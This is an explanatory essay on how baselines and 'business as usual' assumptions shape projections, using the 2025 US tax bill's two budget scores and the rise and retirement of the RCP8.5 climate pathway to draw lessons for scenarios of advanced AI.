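# Business-as-usual and no-intervention baselines in scenarios of advanced AI

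## What a baseline is and what "business as usual" can mean

A baseline is the path against which someone measures the effect of a choice or policy. Nobody can observe that effect directly, because a country that passes a law does not also go through the same years without it. The analyst has to estimate what would have happened without the law and compare. Budget officials and climate researchers do this routinely. Writers on advanced AI, meaning systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work, do it too, often without using the word "baseline", when they describe where AI is heading "by default" or "on the current trajectory" and then argue for or against intervening. How alarming that default looks and how urgent action seems depend a good deal on what the writers assume about governments, the public, accidents and AI companies.

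### Scenario, projection, forecast and baseline

People often use "projection", "scenario" and "forecast" loosely, usually without harm, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has to define them more strictly. In *Impacts, Adaptation and Vulnerability*, a volume of the IPCC's Third Assessment Report, a projection is any description of the future and the path to it, though in climate research the word usually means the output of a model. A scenario is a coherent, plausible account of how the future could go. It need not be presented as likely, and scenarios in the same set can contradict one another. A projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely".

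The same numbers can serve as a projection, a scenario or a forecast. Suppose a researcher takes the recent growth in the computing power that companies use to train AI models and extends the trend to 2030. That is a projection. If she adds an account of the power stations, investment and government cooperation the trend would require, she has a scenario. If she then says she expects it to happen, she has made a forecast, and events can prove her wrong in a way they couldn't before.

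Forecasts can be conditional or all-things-considered. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if a stated condition holds, for example that AI will write most software by a given year if no government restricts the training of large models. An all-things-considered forecast has no such condition and accounts for likely reactions and slowdowns. The two forecasts can give dates years apart and both be sound. It is a mistake to repeat a conditional forecast without its condition, because that makes the claim much stronger without any new evidence.

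A path is a baseline when people use it as a benchmark. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates for the US Congress what bills will cost, assumes in its ten-year baseline that current tax and spending laws generally stay in place. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, these projections "are not predictions". The agency does not try to guess how Congress will amend the law, because it wants a fixed benchmark for measuring proposed bills. The baseline can serve that purpose even if everyone at the agency expects the law to change.

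### Five things a default path can be

Someone who presents a path as the default has held something fixed, but the word "default" does not tell the reader what.

A no-policy baseline assumes no policy on the problem, not even policy already in force. For example, a projection of AI-assisted fraud to 2035 might leave out the European Union's AI Act, which the EU has already passed. Such a baseline is useful for measuring what all the existing rules achieve together, but it does not describe any actual country well.

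A current-policy baseline keeps today's policies and adds no new ones. In the fraud projection, the AI Act would stay in place and no legislature would pass another AI law before 2035. Even specialists don't always distinguish this from a no-policy baseline. The IPCC (2014) glossary defines baseline scenarios as those without climate measures beyond the ones in force, legislated or planned, but notes that authors use the term interchangeably with "no policy scenario". Readers therefore can't tell from the word "baseline" alone whether a scenario includes existing law.

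An all-things-considered forecast describes the most likely path. For example, a forecaster might estimate when most office work will be automated, then add three years to allow for lawsuits, new rules and one or two bad accidents.

The technically feasible pace is the speed AI development would have if no government, company or public reaction slowed it. For example, one could estimate how soon AI systems could do the work of AI researchers if every company trained its next model as soon as it had the chips. An estimate of this pace leaves out more sources of delay than a no-policy baseline, which still allows for customers refusing a product, insurers refusing coverage, and companies holding back a model that frightens their own staff.

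Planners also use worst cases as stress tests. A ministry might draft emergency plans for human-level AI arriving within two years even if it thinks that unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, recommends roughly this. It notes that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and recommends that agencies treat the early arrival of human-level AI the same way. A stress test succeeds if it exposes a weakness in the plans, largely regardless of whether the event ever occurs.

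Of the five, only the most likely path commits its author to a claim about probability. The same curve can still serve as more than one of them. An author who thinks no government will act may offer a current-policy baseline as the most likely path, and may be right, but trends in chips or algorithms are not evidence for that claim about politics. Readers can also mistake a stress test or a technically feasible pace for a prediction that its author never made.

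### Two opposite senses of "business as usual"

The phrase "business as usual" doesn't make clear which of the five an author has in mind. In writing on AI, it can also have opposite meanings.

One sense of "business as usual" comes from climate research. According to the IPCC glossary, much of the literature uses the phrase as a synonym for a baseline, although it has fallen out of favour. In this sense, "business" is the activity that causes the problem, and "as usual" means that nobody takes further steps to curb it. The very high emissions pathway RCP8.5 became widely known by this name. Applied to AI, the phrase means that developers keep building more capable systems as fast as they can and nothing restrains them.

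In its other sense, business as usual means that jobs, institutions and politics carry on more or less undisturbed. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, uses the term this way in a press release titled *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. It criticises what it sees as a widespread assumption among European policymakers that the coming decade will look much like the last. The Centre drew up five scenarios for general-purpose AI, reports large changes in all of them, and argues that existing systems could transform society even without further breakthroughs. But agreement among five scenarios written by one organisation can't establish that business as usual is impossible, as the title claims.

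An official projection can come close to this second sense without using the phrase. In CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), the US economy grows by 2.2 percent in 2026 and then by an average of 1.8 percent a year until 2036, rates that don't suggest an upheaval. CBO lists wider adoption of generative AI as one reason for faster productivity growth, which slow growth in the workforce partly offsets.

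One speaker can warn that business as usual will end in disaster while another insists that business as usual is impossible, and the two may agree completely. The first means that AI developers carry on as they do now. The second means that life carries on as it does now for everyone else, which the developers' work may prevent. The confusion matters most for an audience that hears only one of the speakers. An official who takes "business as usual" to mean a quiet decade will mistake a warning about it for an odd complaint about stability.

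### One bill, two scores

The US budget fight of 2025 is an unusually precise example of how much a baseline can matter. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 scheduled most of its cuts for individuals to expire after 2025. In 2025 Republicans, who controlled both chambers of Congress and the presidency, wrote a bill to make those cuts permanent. It also added new tax cuts and more money for defence and border security, and offset part of the cost by cutting Medicaid (health coverage for people on low incomes), food assistance and clean-energy credits. President Trump signed it as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 4 July 2025.

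The bill's cost is the deficits with the bill minus the deficits in the baseline. Brookings' *What are budget baselines* describes two possible baselines. On a "current law" baseline, temporary provisions expire on schedule, so taxes go up in 2026 and a bill that cancels the increase reduces revenue. On a "current policy" baseline, expiring provisions continue, so extending them costs nothing and only the new measures count. Both baselines keep today's policies and add no new ones, but only the current law baseline treats a policy's expiry date as part of the policy.

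CBO scored the Senate's text of 27 June 2025 against two baselines. For one of them, the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee had used his authority to treat 26 provisions of the 2017 act as already extended. CBO (2025) estimated in its table of 28 June that, on this baseline, the bill would reduce deficits by $507.6 billion over 2025–2034. On current law, the same text would add nearly $3.3 trillion to deficits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025).

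The two baselines also gave opposite results for the final version. In its 21 July table, CBO (2025) estimated that the enacted law would add $3,394 billion to deficits relative to current law, reducing revenue by $4,486 billion and spending by $1,091 billion. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025) reported that the law would reduce deficits by $366 billion relative to current policy.

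In both cases the two scores differ by about $3.8 trillion. This is essentially the cost of extending the old tax cuts, which one method counts as part of the bill and the other includes in the baseline. The Treasury borrows the same amount either way. Even the word "saving" is defensible if read narrowly. *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt*, from the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns against deficits, explains that the Senate bill would add about $500 billion less to the debt than extending all the expiring cuts and doing nothing else.

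The choice of baseline also had legal consequences. The Senate can pass a "reconciliation" bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes it normally needs to end debate, but under the Byrd Rule such a bill may not increase deficits beyond the ten-year budget window. In *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a letter to the committee's senior Democrat, CBO estimated that on its own baseline the tax title would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits within the decade and more after 2034, breaking the rule. On the Senate's baseline, the same title complied because it cut deficits by $0.3 trillion within the decade and added nothing to them after 2034.

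In *One Big Beautiful Bill?*, an assessment for the Tax Policy Center, Gale, Page and colleagues (2026) call this a break with 50 years of budget practice. They note that the Senate mixed its methods, using current policy for the expiring 2017 tax cuts and current law for everything else. This lowered the bill's recorded cost in two ways. The 2017 cuts counted as permanent, so extending them added no recorded cost. New temporary cuts, such as the deductions for tips and overtime pay, counted as temporary, so they had no recorded cost after their expiry. Gale and colleagues put the law's cost at $3,394 billion before interest as written and at $4,687 billion if Congress later makes the new provisions permanent. A future Congress that followed the 2025 precedent could make them permanent at no recorded cost.

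The current-policy baseline can also be defended. Most people do not plan their lives around sunset clauses. The Tax Foundation, a research group that analyses tax policy, estimated that expiry would have raised taxes for 62 percent of filers, few of whom had heard that it was coming, and suggested that the average taxpayer thinks in terms of a current-policy baseline. Full expiry was also unlikely once the party that favoured extension controlled Congress and the White House. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a reply quoted by Brookings, compared this reasoning to that of a tenant who expects the second year of a lease to be free because it only extends the first. Her argument is stronger for measuring the effect on public debt, while the Tax Foundation's is stronger for measuring what households would have noticed in January 2026. A baseline that is a bad forecast can still be the right one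 to use, depending on what one wants to measure.

The White House later published both kinds of answer in a single document, the Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026). Its official scorecards use the baseline that the statute requires, and they show the year's laws, including the tax act, adding an average of $444 billion a year to deficits over ten years. In a footnote, the office objects that this baseline misrepresents current policy and puts the tax act's "true" effect at $1.4 trillion in savings. Congress had by then voted to reset the scorecards to zero.

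Other choices also change the estimate. CBO's conventional estimates leave out extra interest payments and the law's effects on the economy, as CBO (2026) explains in a paper on its methods. The agency's February 2026 outlook includes both, and in it the act adds $4.7 trillion to deficits over 2026–2035. Adjustments like these can change the size of a cost by about a third, but only the change of baseline turned the cost into a saving.

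### What to look for in an AI scenario

Two acts of Congress specify how the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) must build its baseline, and the agency names the baseline under the title of its cost tables. Anyone can see which baseline it used and object to it. No law requires the same for AI scenarios, so readers have to look for the assumptions.

Four of them matter most, because each could slow AI development or change its direction. Regulation means binding rules, from reporting duties to limits on what companies may train or release. Backlash is public or political opposition strong enough to affect what AI companies can do, whether or not it leads to new laws. Incidents are accidents and misuse that cause visible harm, and they often matter because a serious one can lead to both regulation and backlash. Restraint is a company's own decision to pause, delay or limit the training or release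 of AI systems.

An author can include some reactions and leave out others. CBO's cost estimates, for example, account for farmers planting different crops under a new farm policy and patients seeking more treatment when Medicare pays more for it, but not for Congress later changing its mind. An AI scenario may likewise have companies racing to respond to each other's releases while legislatures take no action for ten years. A scenario has a built-in response if its events cause a reaction, such as a cyberattack that leads to a licensing law. Leaving out such responses amounts to assuming that governments and the public will see the events described and do nothing.

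A scenario can reasonably leave out things that might slow AI development. Someone who wants to know how fast AI could go has good reason to ignore possible new laws, just as CBO has good reason to ignore laws the next Congress might pass. But readers need to know what has been left out. For any account of AI's default path, they should check which of regulation, backlash, incidents and company restraint it omits, and whether the omissions are stated.

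## How a high-emissions pathway came to be called business as usual

In climate research, many readers forgot what one baseline left out. RCP8.5 started as a deliberately high emissions pathway, one of many that assumed no climate policy. Within a few years, scientists, government assessors and journalists were calling it "business as usual", and many people took it to be the future the world was heading for. Two critics challenged the label in *Nature* in 2020, and researchers dropped the pathway from their new scenario set in 2026, but by then the label had appeared in hundreds of papers.

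### A shortcut for climate modellers

The IPCC coordinated the scenarios for its own assessments until April 2006, when it decided to leave that job to researchers. In September 2007, more than 130 scientists, officials and other users of scenarios met at Noordwijkerhout in the Netherlands to plan a new set. One of their main problems was time, according to the IPCC's report of the meeting, *Towards New Scenarios for Analysis of Emissions, Climate Change, Impacts, and Response* (2008). Researchers had mostly worked in sequence. Energy and economic modellers described future population, growth and technology and worked out the emissions. Climate modellers then ran those emissions through their models, which took a lot of time and money. When the economic assumptions changed, the climate modellers had to start again, although the change seldom made a detectable difference to the simulated climate.

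To save time, participants at the meeting agreed that researchers would pick a few paths of greenhouse gas concentrations from published scenarios and give them to climate modellers straight away. Meanwhile, other teams would write new accounts of how society might develop, and everyone would combine the work by 2012. The planners named the paths "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs. They rejected the word "benchmark" because it might suggest that these scenarios had a special status.

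van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues (2011), in *The representative concentration pathways*, describe the selection. Of 324 published scenarios, 37 met the criteria, and the organisers chose four levels to span the range, from strict climate policy at the bottom to none at the top. The levels had to lie about two watts per square metre apart, or the climate models would have produced results too similar to tell apart. The planners also wanted an even number, because users tend to take the middle one of three or five as the best estimate. The IPCC report states outright that no pathway is a "best guess". An even number removed the temptation to pick the middle pathway, but not the temptation to pick the top one.

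### What 8.5 watts per square metre means

The number in each pathway's name is its radiative forcing in 2100. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, a climate research group at the University of Victoria in Canada, defined forcing in a 2021 brief as the net change in the balance between incoming sunlight and outgoing heat at the top of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Greenhouse gases hold back some of the outgoing heat, and the planet warms in response. In RCP8.5, human activity shifts the balance by 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface between pre-industrial times and 2100.

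The IPCC report gives a simple formula for converting forcing into a concentration of carbon dioxide:

*C* = 278 × e^(*F* / 5.325)

*F* is the forcing, and *C* is the concentration, in parts per million, at which carbon dioxide alone would have the same effect. With no forcing, *C* is 278, roughly the pre-industrial level. A forcing of 8.5 gives about 1,370, almost five times as much. RCP6 gives about 850 and RCP4.5 about 650. The report gives 375 for 2005, which corresponds to a forcing of about 1.6 watts.

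Different societies can produce the same level of forcing. For example, forcing could reach 8.5 watts per square metre with a large, poor population burning coal or a smaller, rich one burning more fuel per person. The planners wanted this flexibility so that researchers could pair one set of computationally demanding climate simulations with several accounts of society. But each pathway still needed a specific scenario to supply its emissions, and the one used for RCP8.5 was unusual.

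### The world behind the pathway

A team at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria produced RCP8.5, starting from a scenario it had published in 2007, which revised the A2 storyline from a 2000 IPCC report. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a world whose population reaches 12 billion in 2100. Income per head grows slowly, to about $20,000 in 2005 dollars, well below the median in the literature, and the gap between rich and poor countries narrows little. Countries trade little energy and technology with each other and rely on domestic fuels.

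Van Vuuren and colleagues use a standard formula in which emissions equal population times income per person, times the energy used per dollar of income, times the emissions per unit of energy. In RCP8.5, population and income per person give a world economy of about $250 trillion, which is not extreme for such scenarios. The high emissions come largely from the energy used per dollar and the emissions per unit of energy.

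In the high-emissions pathway, energy use per dollar falls by only 0.5 percent a year, compared with about 1 percent a year between 1940 and 2000. At the historical rate, the same economy would need about 40 percent less energy in 2100. Instead, energy demand nearly triples. Emissions per unit of energy stay roughly constant because Riahi and colleagues assume slow progress in renewables, whose costs fall by less than 10 percent each time capacity doubles, so fossil fuels stay cheaper. Conventional oil and gas become scarce, and coal use grows almost tenfold by 2100.

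A tenfold increase in coal seemed less odd in 2007 than it does now. *Worst climate scenario probably won't happen, scientists say* (Harvey, 2020) quotes Justin Ritchie, a researcher at the University of British Columbia, as saying that China was building an "unbelievable" number of coal plants at the time. He described RCP8.5 as roughly what would happen if that boom continued for 90 years or more.

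In the high-emissions pathway, annual greenhouse gas emissions triple between 2000 and 2100, to the equivalent of about 120 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Energy accounts for about three quarters of the increase, and most of the rest comes from fertiliser, livestock and rice. Riahi and colleagues do not say how much warming would follow, but the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium gives a figure of about 5°C by the end of the century.

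RCP8.5 includes no climate policy, but it does include other environmental policy. Riahi and colleagues assume that governments carry out all existing and planned air-quality laws up to 2030, and that countries then tighten them further once income passes $5,000 per head. Global sulphur dioxide emissions fall by about a quarter between 2000 and 2030, and by 2100 the power sector emits almost none, though it still emits vast amounts of carbon dioxide. RCP8.5 is therefore a no-policy baseline for climate, but for air pollution it starts from current policy and assumes that people demand cleaner air as they grow richer. It assumes no such response to climate change, even with five degrees of warming. Riahi and colleagues justify the difference by noting that air-quality laws, unlike climate policy, already existed in many countries. The assumption is a sensible way to isolate the effect of climate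 policy, but it would be strange as a prediction of how people behave.

### One high case among many

Van Vuuren and colleagues place RCP8.5's forcing near the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available when the planners chose it, though they also found around 40 published scenarios with similar forcing. Most scenarios without climate policy ended the century emitting 15 to 20 billion tonnes of carbon a year, which is close to RCP6.

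RCP8.5's place at the 90th percentile shows that it was higher than most published scenarios, but it does not mean emissions had a 10 percent chance of reaching that level. Modelling teams often publish scenarios for joint exercises that specify the inputs, or to match earlier work, so the number of scenarios at a given level partly reflects what the organisers asked for. The IPCC report warns against treating the distribution of scenarios as a measure of likelihood.

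Detlef van Vuuren, who led the overview paper on the RCPs, thought RCP8.5 less likely than a middling pathway. He told Hausfather (2019), for the Carbon Brief explainer *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, that a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre requires several things to go the same way at once, such as high population growth together with heavy coal use. A forcing of 6 or 7 watts can come about in many more ways, because every factor can take a medium value, or a high value for one can offset a low value for another. This argument assumes that the factors are at least partly independent, but a world with slow technological progress might well do badly on several of the others too.

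Later modelling supported him. In 2017 researchers published the new accounts of society that the planners had wanted by 2012. Hausfather reports that the models could reach 8.5 watts without climate policy in only one of the five. The middle account came out at about 6.5. The one that reached 8.5 was nearly the opposite of the original RCP8.5 world, with very fast economic growth and a population that peaks around 2050 and then declines to roughly today's level.

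### From "a" to "the"

The term "business as usual" came from the researchers who developed RCP8.5. In their conclusion, Keywan Riahi and colleagues call it "a high-emission business as usual scenario" compared with the rest of the literature. The phrase is accurate if "business as usual" simply means a baseline, as it often did in climate research, because RCP8.5 was a high baseline among many. But the words "a" and "high-emission", which convey this, were easy to drop. Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

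The make-up of the set probably mattered more than the wording. Earlier IPCC scenario sets contained only no-policy scenarios, so a researcher who wanted to show a world without climate policy had several to choose from. The four RCPs included only one, RCP8.5. RCP6 might have served as another, since van Vuuren and colleagues write that it can count as either a medium baseline or a weak climate policy, but the team that produced it had included policy. The new accounts of society, which offered a wider choice of baselines, were five years late. When the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report came out in 2013 and 2014, RCP8.5 was therefore the available choice for anyone who needed a "without policy" line on a chart.

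Hausfather found that hundreds of papers published in the years after that report called RCP8.5 the "business as usual" outcome. He blames poor communication between the energy modellers, who knew how the pathway had come about, and the climate modellers, who used it. Glen Peters, a climate policy researcher in Oslo, told him in 2019 that only a tiny number of modellers still understood why the RCPs were developed.

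Hausfather identifies the Fourth National Climate Assessment, the US government's main review of climate science, as a prominent source of the claim that actual emissions were tracking RCP8.5. But scenario writers start all their pathways from the same recent year, so the pathways lie close together for the first decade or so, and actual emissions will seem to follow several of them. Peters thought total emissions could not show whether the world was on track for any particular scenario. A match in 2018 could not confirm the tenfold rise in coal use that RCP8.5 projects by 2100.

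By early 2020 journalists were using the label to explain the pathway's purpose. Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* described RCP8.5 as meant to give policymakers a glimpse of a "business as usual" world, although the article was about two scientists who objected to that description. Harvey, reporting on the same objection for E&E News, wrote that climate studies usually framed the pathway as the outcome the world would experience if current conditions continued and governments enacted no climate policy in future.

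By this point, the description of RCP8.5 had changed twice. It was first called one high no-policy baseline, then *the* no-policy baseline, and then the path that current conditions would produce, which is a current-policy baseline and, to many readers, a forecast. Each change made the claim stronger without new evidence about the scenario's assumptions, such as those about population and coal. The second change was also becoming harder to defend, because countries had adopted climate policies since 2011 and solar and wind power had become much cheaper.

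Warnings against this use had been in print all along. The planners had stated that none of the pathways was a best guess. Moss, Edmonds and colleagues, as quoted by Hausfather, ruled out using RCP8.5 as the no-policy reference for the other RCPs in *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (2010), because the scenarios behind the four pathways differed in much more than policy. In 2019, van Vuuren told Hausfather that RCP8.5 was "never meant to be a business-as-usual scenario".

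### Why researchers kept using it

Researchers had good reasons to use RCP8.5, and most did not depend on its being likely. The main reason is that the effects of strong warming are easier to distinguish from natural climate variation, which simulations also contain. Suppose rainfall in some region normally swings by 10 percent from one decade to the next. If strong warming would cut it by 30 percent, a few simulations will reveal the change, but if mild warming would cut it by 5 percent, researchers need many more to distinguish the change from chance. A high pathway therefore gives clearer results for the same amount of computing, which Hausfather notes is especially useful in studies that try to separate human influence from natural variation.

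Another reason was continuity. The planners chose the Austrian team's model for the high pathway partly because it could supply an updated version of A2, so that climate modellers could compare new results with those in earlier assessments. Researchers who study impacts had also asked for a scenario with a lot of warming and a vulnerable population, and RCP8.5 had both. Once a body of studies had used RCP8.5, researchers had a reason to use it in new ones. Limited computing power also favoured it. According to the IPCC report, climate modellers agreed that teams unable to run all four pathways should at least run the highest and the lowest.

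Some scientists also defended RCP8.5 as a way to study high-end risk. Warming depends on the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and thawing permafrost or burning forests could add to what people emit. When climate models calculated concentrations from RCP8.5's emissions, carbon dioxide ended up 44 parts per million higher on average than in the official pathway, so somewhat lower emissions might still produce the official concentrations. Richard Betts, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, told Inside Climate News that planners of coastal defences need to consider unlikely but severe outcomes as well as the most probable one.

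This is a strong argument for using a high-emissions pathway as a stress test. A sea wall built for five degrees of warming is not a mistake if the warming turns out to be three. The problem arises when someone subtracts a policy scenario from the same simulations to estimate what the policy achieves.

### The same policy from two starting points

Riahi and colleagues used RCP8.5 as a baseline in their own paper, and the emissions cuts they calculated depend heavily on that starting point. In RCP8.5, people emit about 7,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century. The team then calculated the cheapest way to hold forcing to lower levels, starting from that baseline. Limiting forcing to 6 watts per square metre means avoiding about 40 percent of those emissions, 4.5 watts about 60 percent, and 2.6 watts 87 percent.

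Meeting the same two stricter targets avoids much less carbon dioxide if the world without climate policy would have ended up at 6 watts, close to where most no-policy scenarios did. The amounts below are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide and follow from the team's rounded percentages.

| Target for 2100 | Emitted over the century | Avoided, measured from RCP8.5 | Avoided, measured from 6 watts |
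|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 watts per square metre | 2,920 | 4,380 | 1,460 |
| 2.6 watts per square metre | 950 | 6,350 | 3,430 |

The moderate policy avoids three times as much carbon dioxide when measured against RCP8.5 as against the middle path, and the strict policy avoids nearly twice as much. Each policy's emissions are the same whichever baseline is used. The middle path, the 6-watt case, is only a stand-in for a middling no-policy world, because Riahi and colleagues produced it by limiting emissions in RCP8.5, but the results would be similar for any baseline with the same total emissions.

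The gap in damage is probably wider than the gap in tonnes. Suppose, as some economic models do, that damage grows with the square of warming, and that a policy holds warming to 2°C. If warming would otherwise reach 5°C, the policy reduces damage by 21 units, from 25 to 4. If it would otherwise reach 3°C, the policy reduces damage by 5 units, from 9 to 4. The policy looks about four times as valuable against the higher baseline. Real damage estimates are far less tidy, but any model in which each extra degree does more harm than the last will also widen the gap.

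Moss and colleagues warned about a further error, which is to simulate the climate under RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 and report the difference as the benefit of climate policy. RCP4.5 comes from a different team's scenario, which assumes a smaller population and faster technical progress, so part of the difference between the two pathways would exist even if neither world had any climate policy.

A high baseline also makes policy look more expensive. In *Emissions*, a commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) argued that getting from 3°C to well below 2°C would take much less additional investment than getting there from 5°C. An advocate of climate action can therefore use RCP8.5 to show how much harm a policy would prevent, and an opponent can use it to argue that the policy is unaffordable.

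Riahi and colleagues wrote that the measures and costs needed to reach any of their targets would have been different had they started from a more sustainable baseline. Their 2.6 W/m² scenario has to cut emissions per unit of energy about five times as fast as the world did between 1940 and 2000, which is a huge task from any baseline. But it also requires energy use per dollar of GDP to fall by about 1 percent a year, roughly the rate the world had already sustained for sixty years. Because energy use per dollar falls only half as fast in RCP8.5, the difference counts as an effect of climate policy.

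## Why the climate baseline was abandoned, and what replaced it

In January 2020 Hausfather and Peters asked researchers and journalists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. They worried that people who believed disaster was certain might give up, and that officials would plan for the wrong future. Six years later, the researchers who design the common climate scenarios agreed that emissions as high as RCP8.5's were no longer plausible. By then people, including President Trump, were also arguing about why emissions had stayed below that pathway.

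### What emissions had done by 2020

The case against RCP8.5 relied on new energy projections. The figures appear in *A 3C World Is Now “Business as Usual”*, an article from the Breakthrough Institute, the California research group where Hausfather then worked. In 2019 the International Energy Agency and the UN Environment Programme each published a report suggesting that global emissions would stay fairly flat for the next few decades. Under the policies and pledges of the time, the world would warm by about 3°C by 2100, compared with 4 to 5°C in many baselines that researchers still used. The article's title applied the term "business as usual" to the lower figure.

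Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later in 2020 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that total human carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1 percent of those in RCP8.5. They also judged RCP8.5 the best match until mid-century under policies that governments had adopted or announced, and therefore useful for planning over that period.

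Hausfather and Peters replied that the result depended on the set of scenarios. In the newer set, SSP5-8.5 had replaced RCP8.5. When they applied the same method to that set, two medium scenarios, SSP2-4.5 and SSP4-6.0, matched near-term cumulative emissions much better than SSP5-8.5 did.

Cumulative emissions also differ little at first when two paths diverge. Suppose actual emissions and a scenario's emissions are both 35 billion tonnes a year for ten years, then rise to 37 and 40 billion tonnes respectively. After five years at those levels, annual emissions differ by about 8 percent, but the totals differ by less than 3 percent. A close match between the totals in 2020 was therefore weak evidence about emissions in 2050, and even weaker evidence about 2100.

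Later emissions data supported the critics. According to *Factcheck*, a Carbon Brief article by McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), emissions roughly tracked RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then flattened, and over the past decade stayed closer to RCP4.5. Hausfather took part in the dispute, and Peters helps maintain the chart behind this comparison, but the flattening is not in doubt.

In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, the climate scientist Michael Mann (2020) objected that 3°C was too reassuring. He cited a 2016 study that put warming under current policies at 3.2°C, with up to a 17 percent chance of more than 4.1°C. Even that study left out carbon-cycle feedbacks, in which warming releases more carbon from forests and soils. Mann, then in Australia, estimated that the season's fires had released about twice as much carbon as the country's fossil fuels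 had in a year. He added that the newest climate models showed more warming than the previous generation, and concluded that it was very hard to rule out more than 4°C under existing policies.

This is a good reason to prepare for high warming, but it doesn't make high emissions any more likely. Mann's 4°C of warming could happen with moderate coal use if the climate is sensitive enough, so someone can accept all his numbers and still reject RCP8.5 as a baseline.

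Gavin Schmidt, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, thought the fuss was out of proportion. In *BAU wow wow*, Schmidt (2020) proposed rating a critique by the edits it would require, from one star for changing a sentence or two to four stars for rewriting all papers from scratch. He did not object to dropping the term "business as usual", which the IPCC had already suggested, but he found the change "just not very substantive".

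He was right for much of climate physics. A team that used RCP8.5 to distinguish a change in rainfall from natural variation can drop the "business as usual" label and keep its result. But a study that estimates a policy's benefit by subtracting a policy scenario from RCP8.5 depends on that label being accurate. A likelier baseline would make the estimated benefit much smaller, so rewording the study would not correct the estimate.

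### Seven scenarios with plain names

Every six or seven years, climate modelling centres around the world run a common set of simulations under the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, or CMIP. Planning for the scenarios in its seventh round, CMIP7, began at a meeting in Reading in June 2023. The organisers sent drafts to an advisory group of about 80 people and then opened them to public review. Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues published the final design in April 2026 in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*.

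They write that the high emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions, and they cite Hausfather and Peters's 2020 commentary in support. By "plausible" they mean having a non-negligible likelihood, which they acknowledge is a subjective judgement. They also dropped the lowest emission paths of the previous set, because emissions had not started to fall rapidly in 2020 as those paths assumed.

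The new scenarios are named after their emissions paths. Hausfather (2026) ran them through a simple climate model in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*. The table gives his central estimates of warming since the late nineteenth century, with the 5th to 95th percentile range. "Net zero" means that people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit.

| Scenario | What happens to climate policy | CO₂ emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
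|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back existing policies | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | As High until mid-century, then rapid cuts to net zero by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies of 2025 continue, with no new ones | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | As Medium until 2040, then gradual cuts to net zero by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Cuts aim to keep warming likely below 2°C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
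| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts, then very large removals of CO₂ from the air | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Cuts as fast as the modellers find plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

High describes a world that adopts climate policy and then gives it up, unlike RCP8.5, which described a world that never adopted it. In High's storyline, countries turn nationalist, cooperation on climate collapses and interest in fossil fuels revives. As possible causes, Van Vuuren and colleagues suggest local opposition that blocks wind farms, voters' worries about jobs in fossil fuel industries, and solar and wind power no longer getting cheaper if the materials for them became scarce or hard to trade. They state that High is neither a "business-as-usual" scenario nor the no-policy reference for the other six.

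Even with the rollback, High emits only half as much carbon dioxide as SSP5-8.5 between 2024 and 2100. In 2100 it emits 55 billion tonnes, compared with 126 billion in SSP5-8.5. Hausfather argues that cheap solar panels, wind turbines and batteries would stay in use even if the laws that promoted them were repealed, so a rollback would not bring coal back on the scale of RCP8.5. The climate in High is still dangerous. Warming could exceed 4°C by 2100, according to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the modellers' consortium. Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, points out that High reaches 8.5 watts per square metre only about 20 years later than RCP8.5 did.

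Medium is a current-policy baseline, so it includes only policies that governments are implementing. It leaves out their pledges under the Paris Agreement, and their net-zero targets unless explicit policies back them up. The modellers assumed that policies with an end date continue past that date, as Senate Republicans did with the 2017 tax cuts.

In High-to-Low and Medium-to-Low, the world changes course. Van Vuuren and colleagues suggest that governments in High-to-Low might act after seeing the effects of climate change. In Medium-to-Low, political obstacles ease as the damage grows and clean technology gets cheaper. The modellers wrote these responses into the storylines by hand. However, none of the seven scenarios includes the effects of warming on harvests, energy use or economic growth, because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate those effects and would otherwise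 count them twice. The modellers therefore call the scenarios plausible only on the assumption that climate change has no impacts, an assumption that matters most for High.

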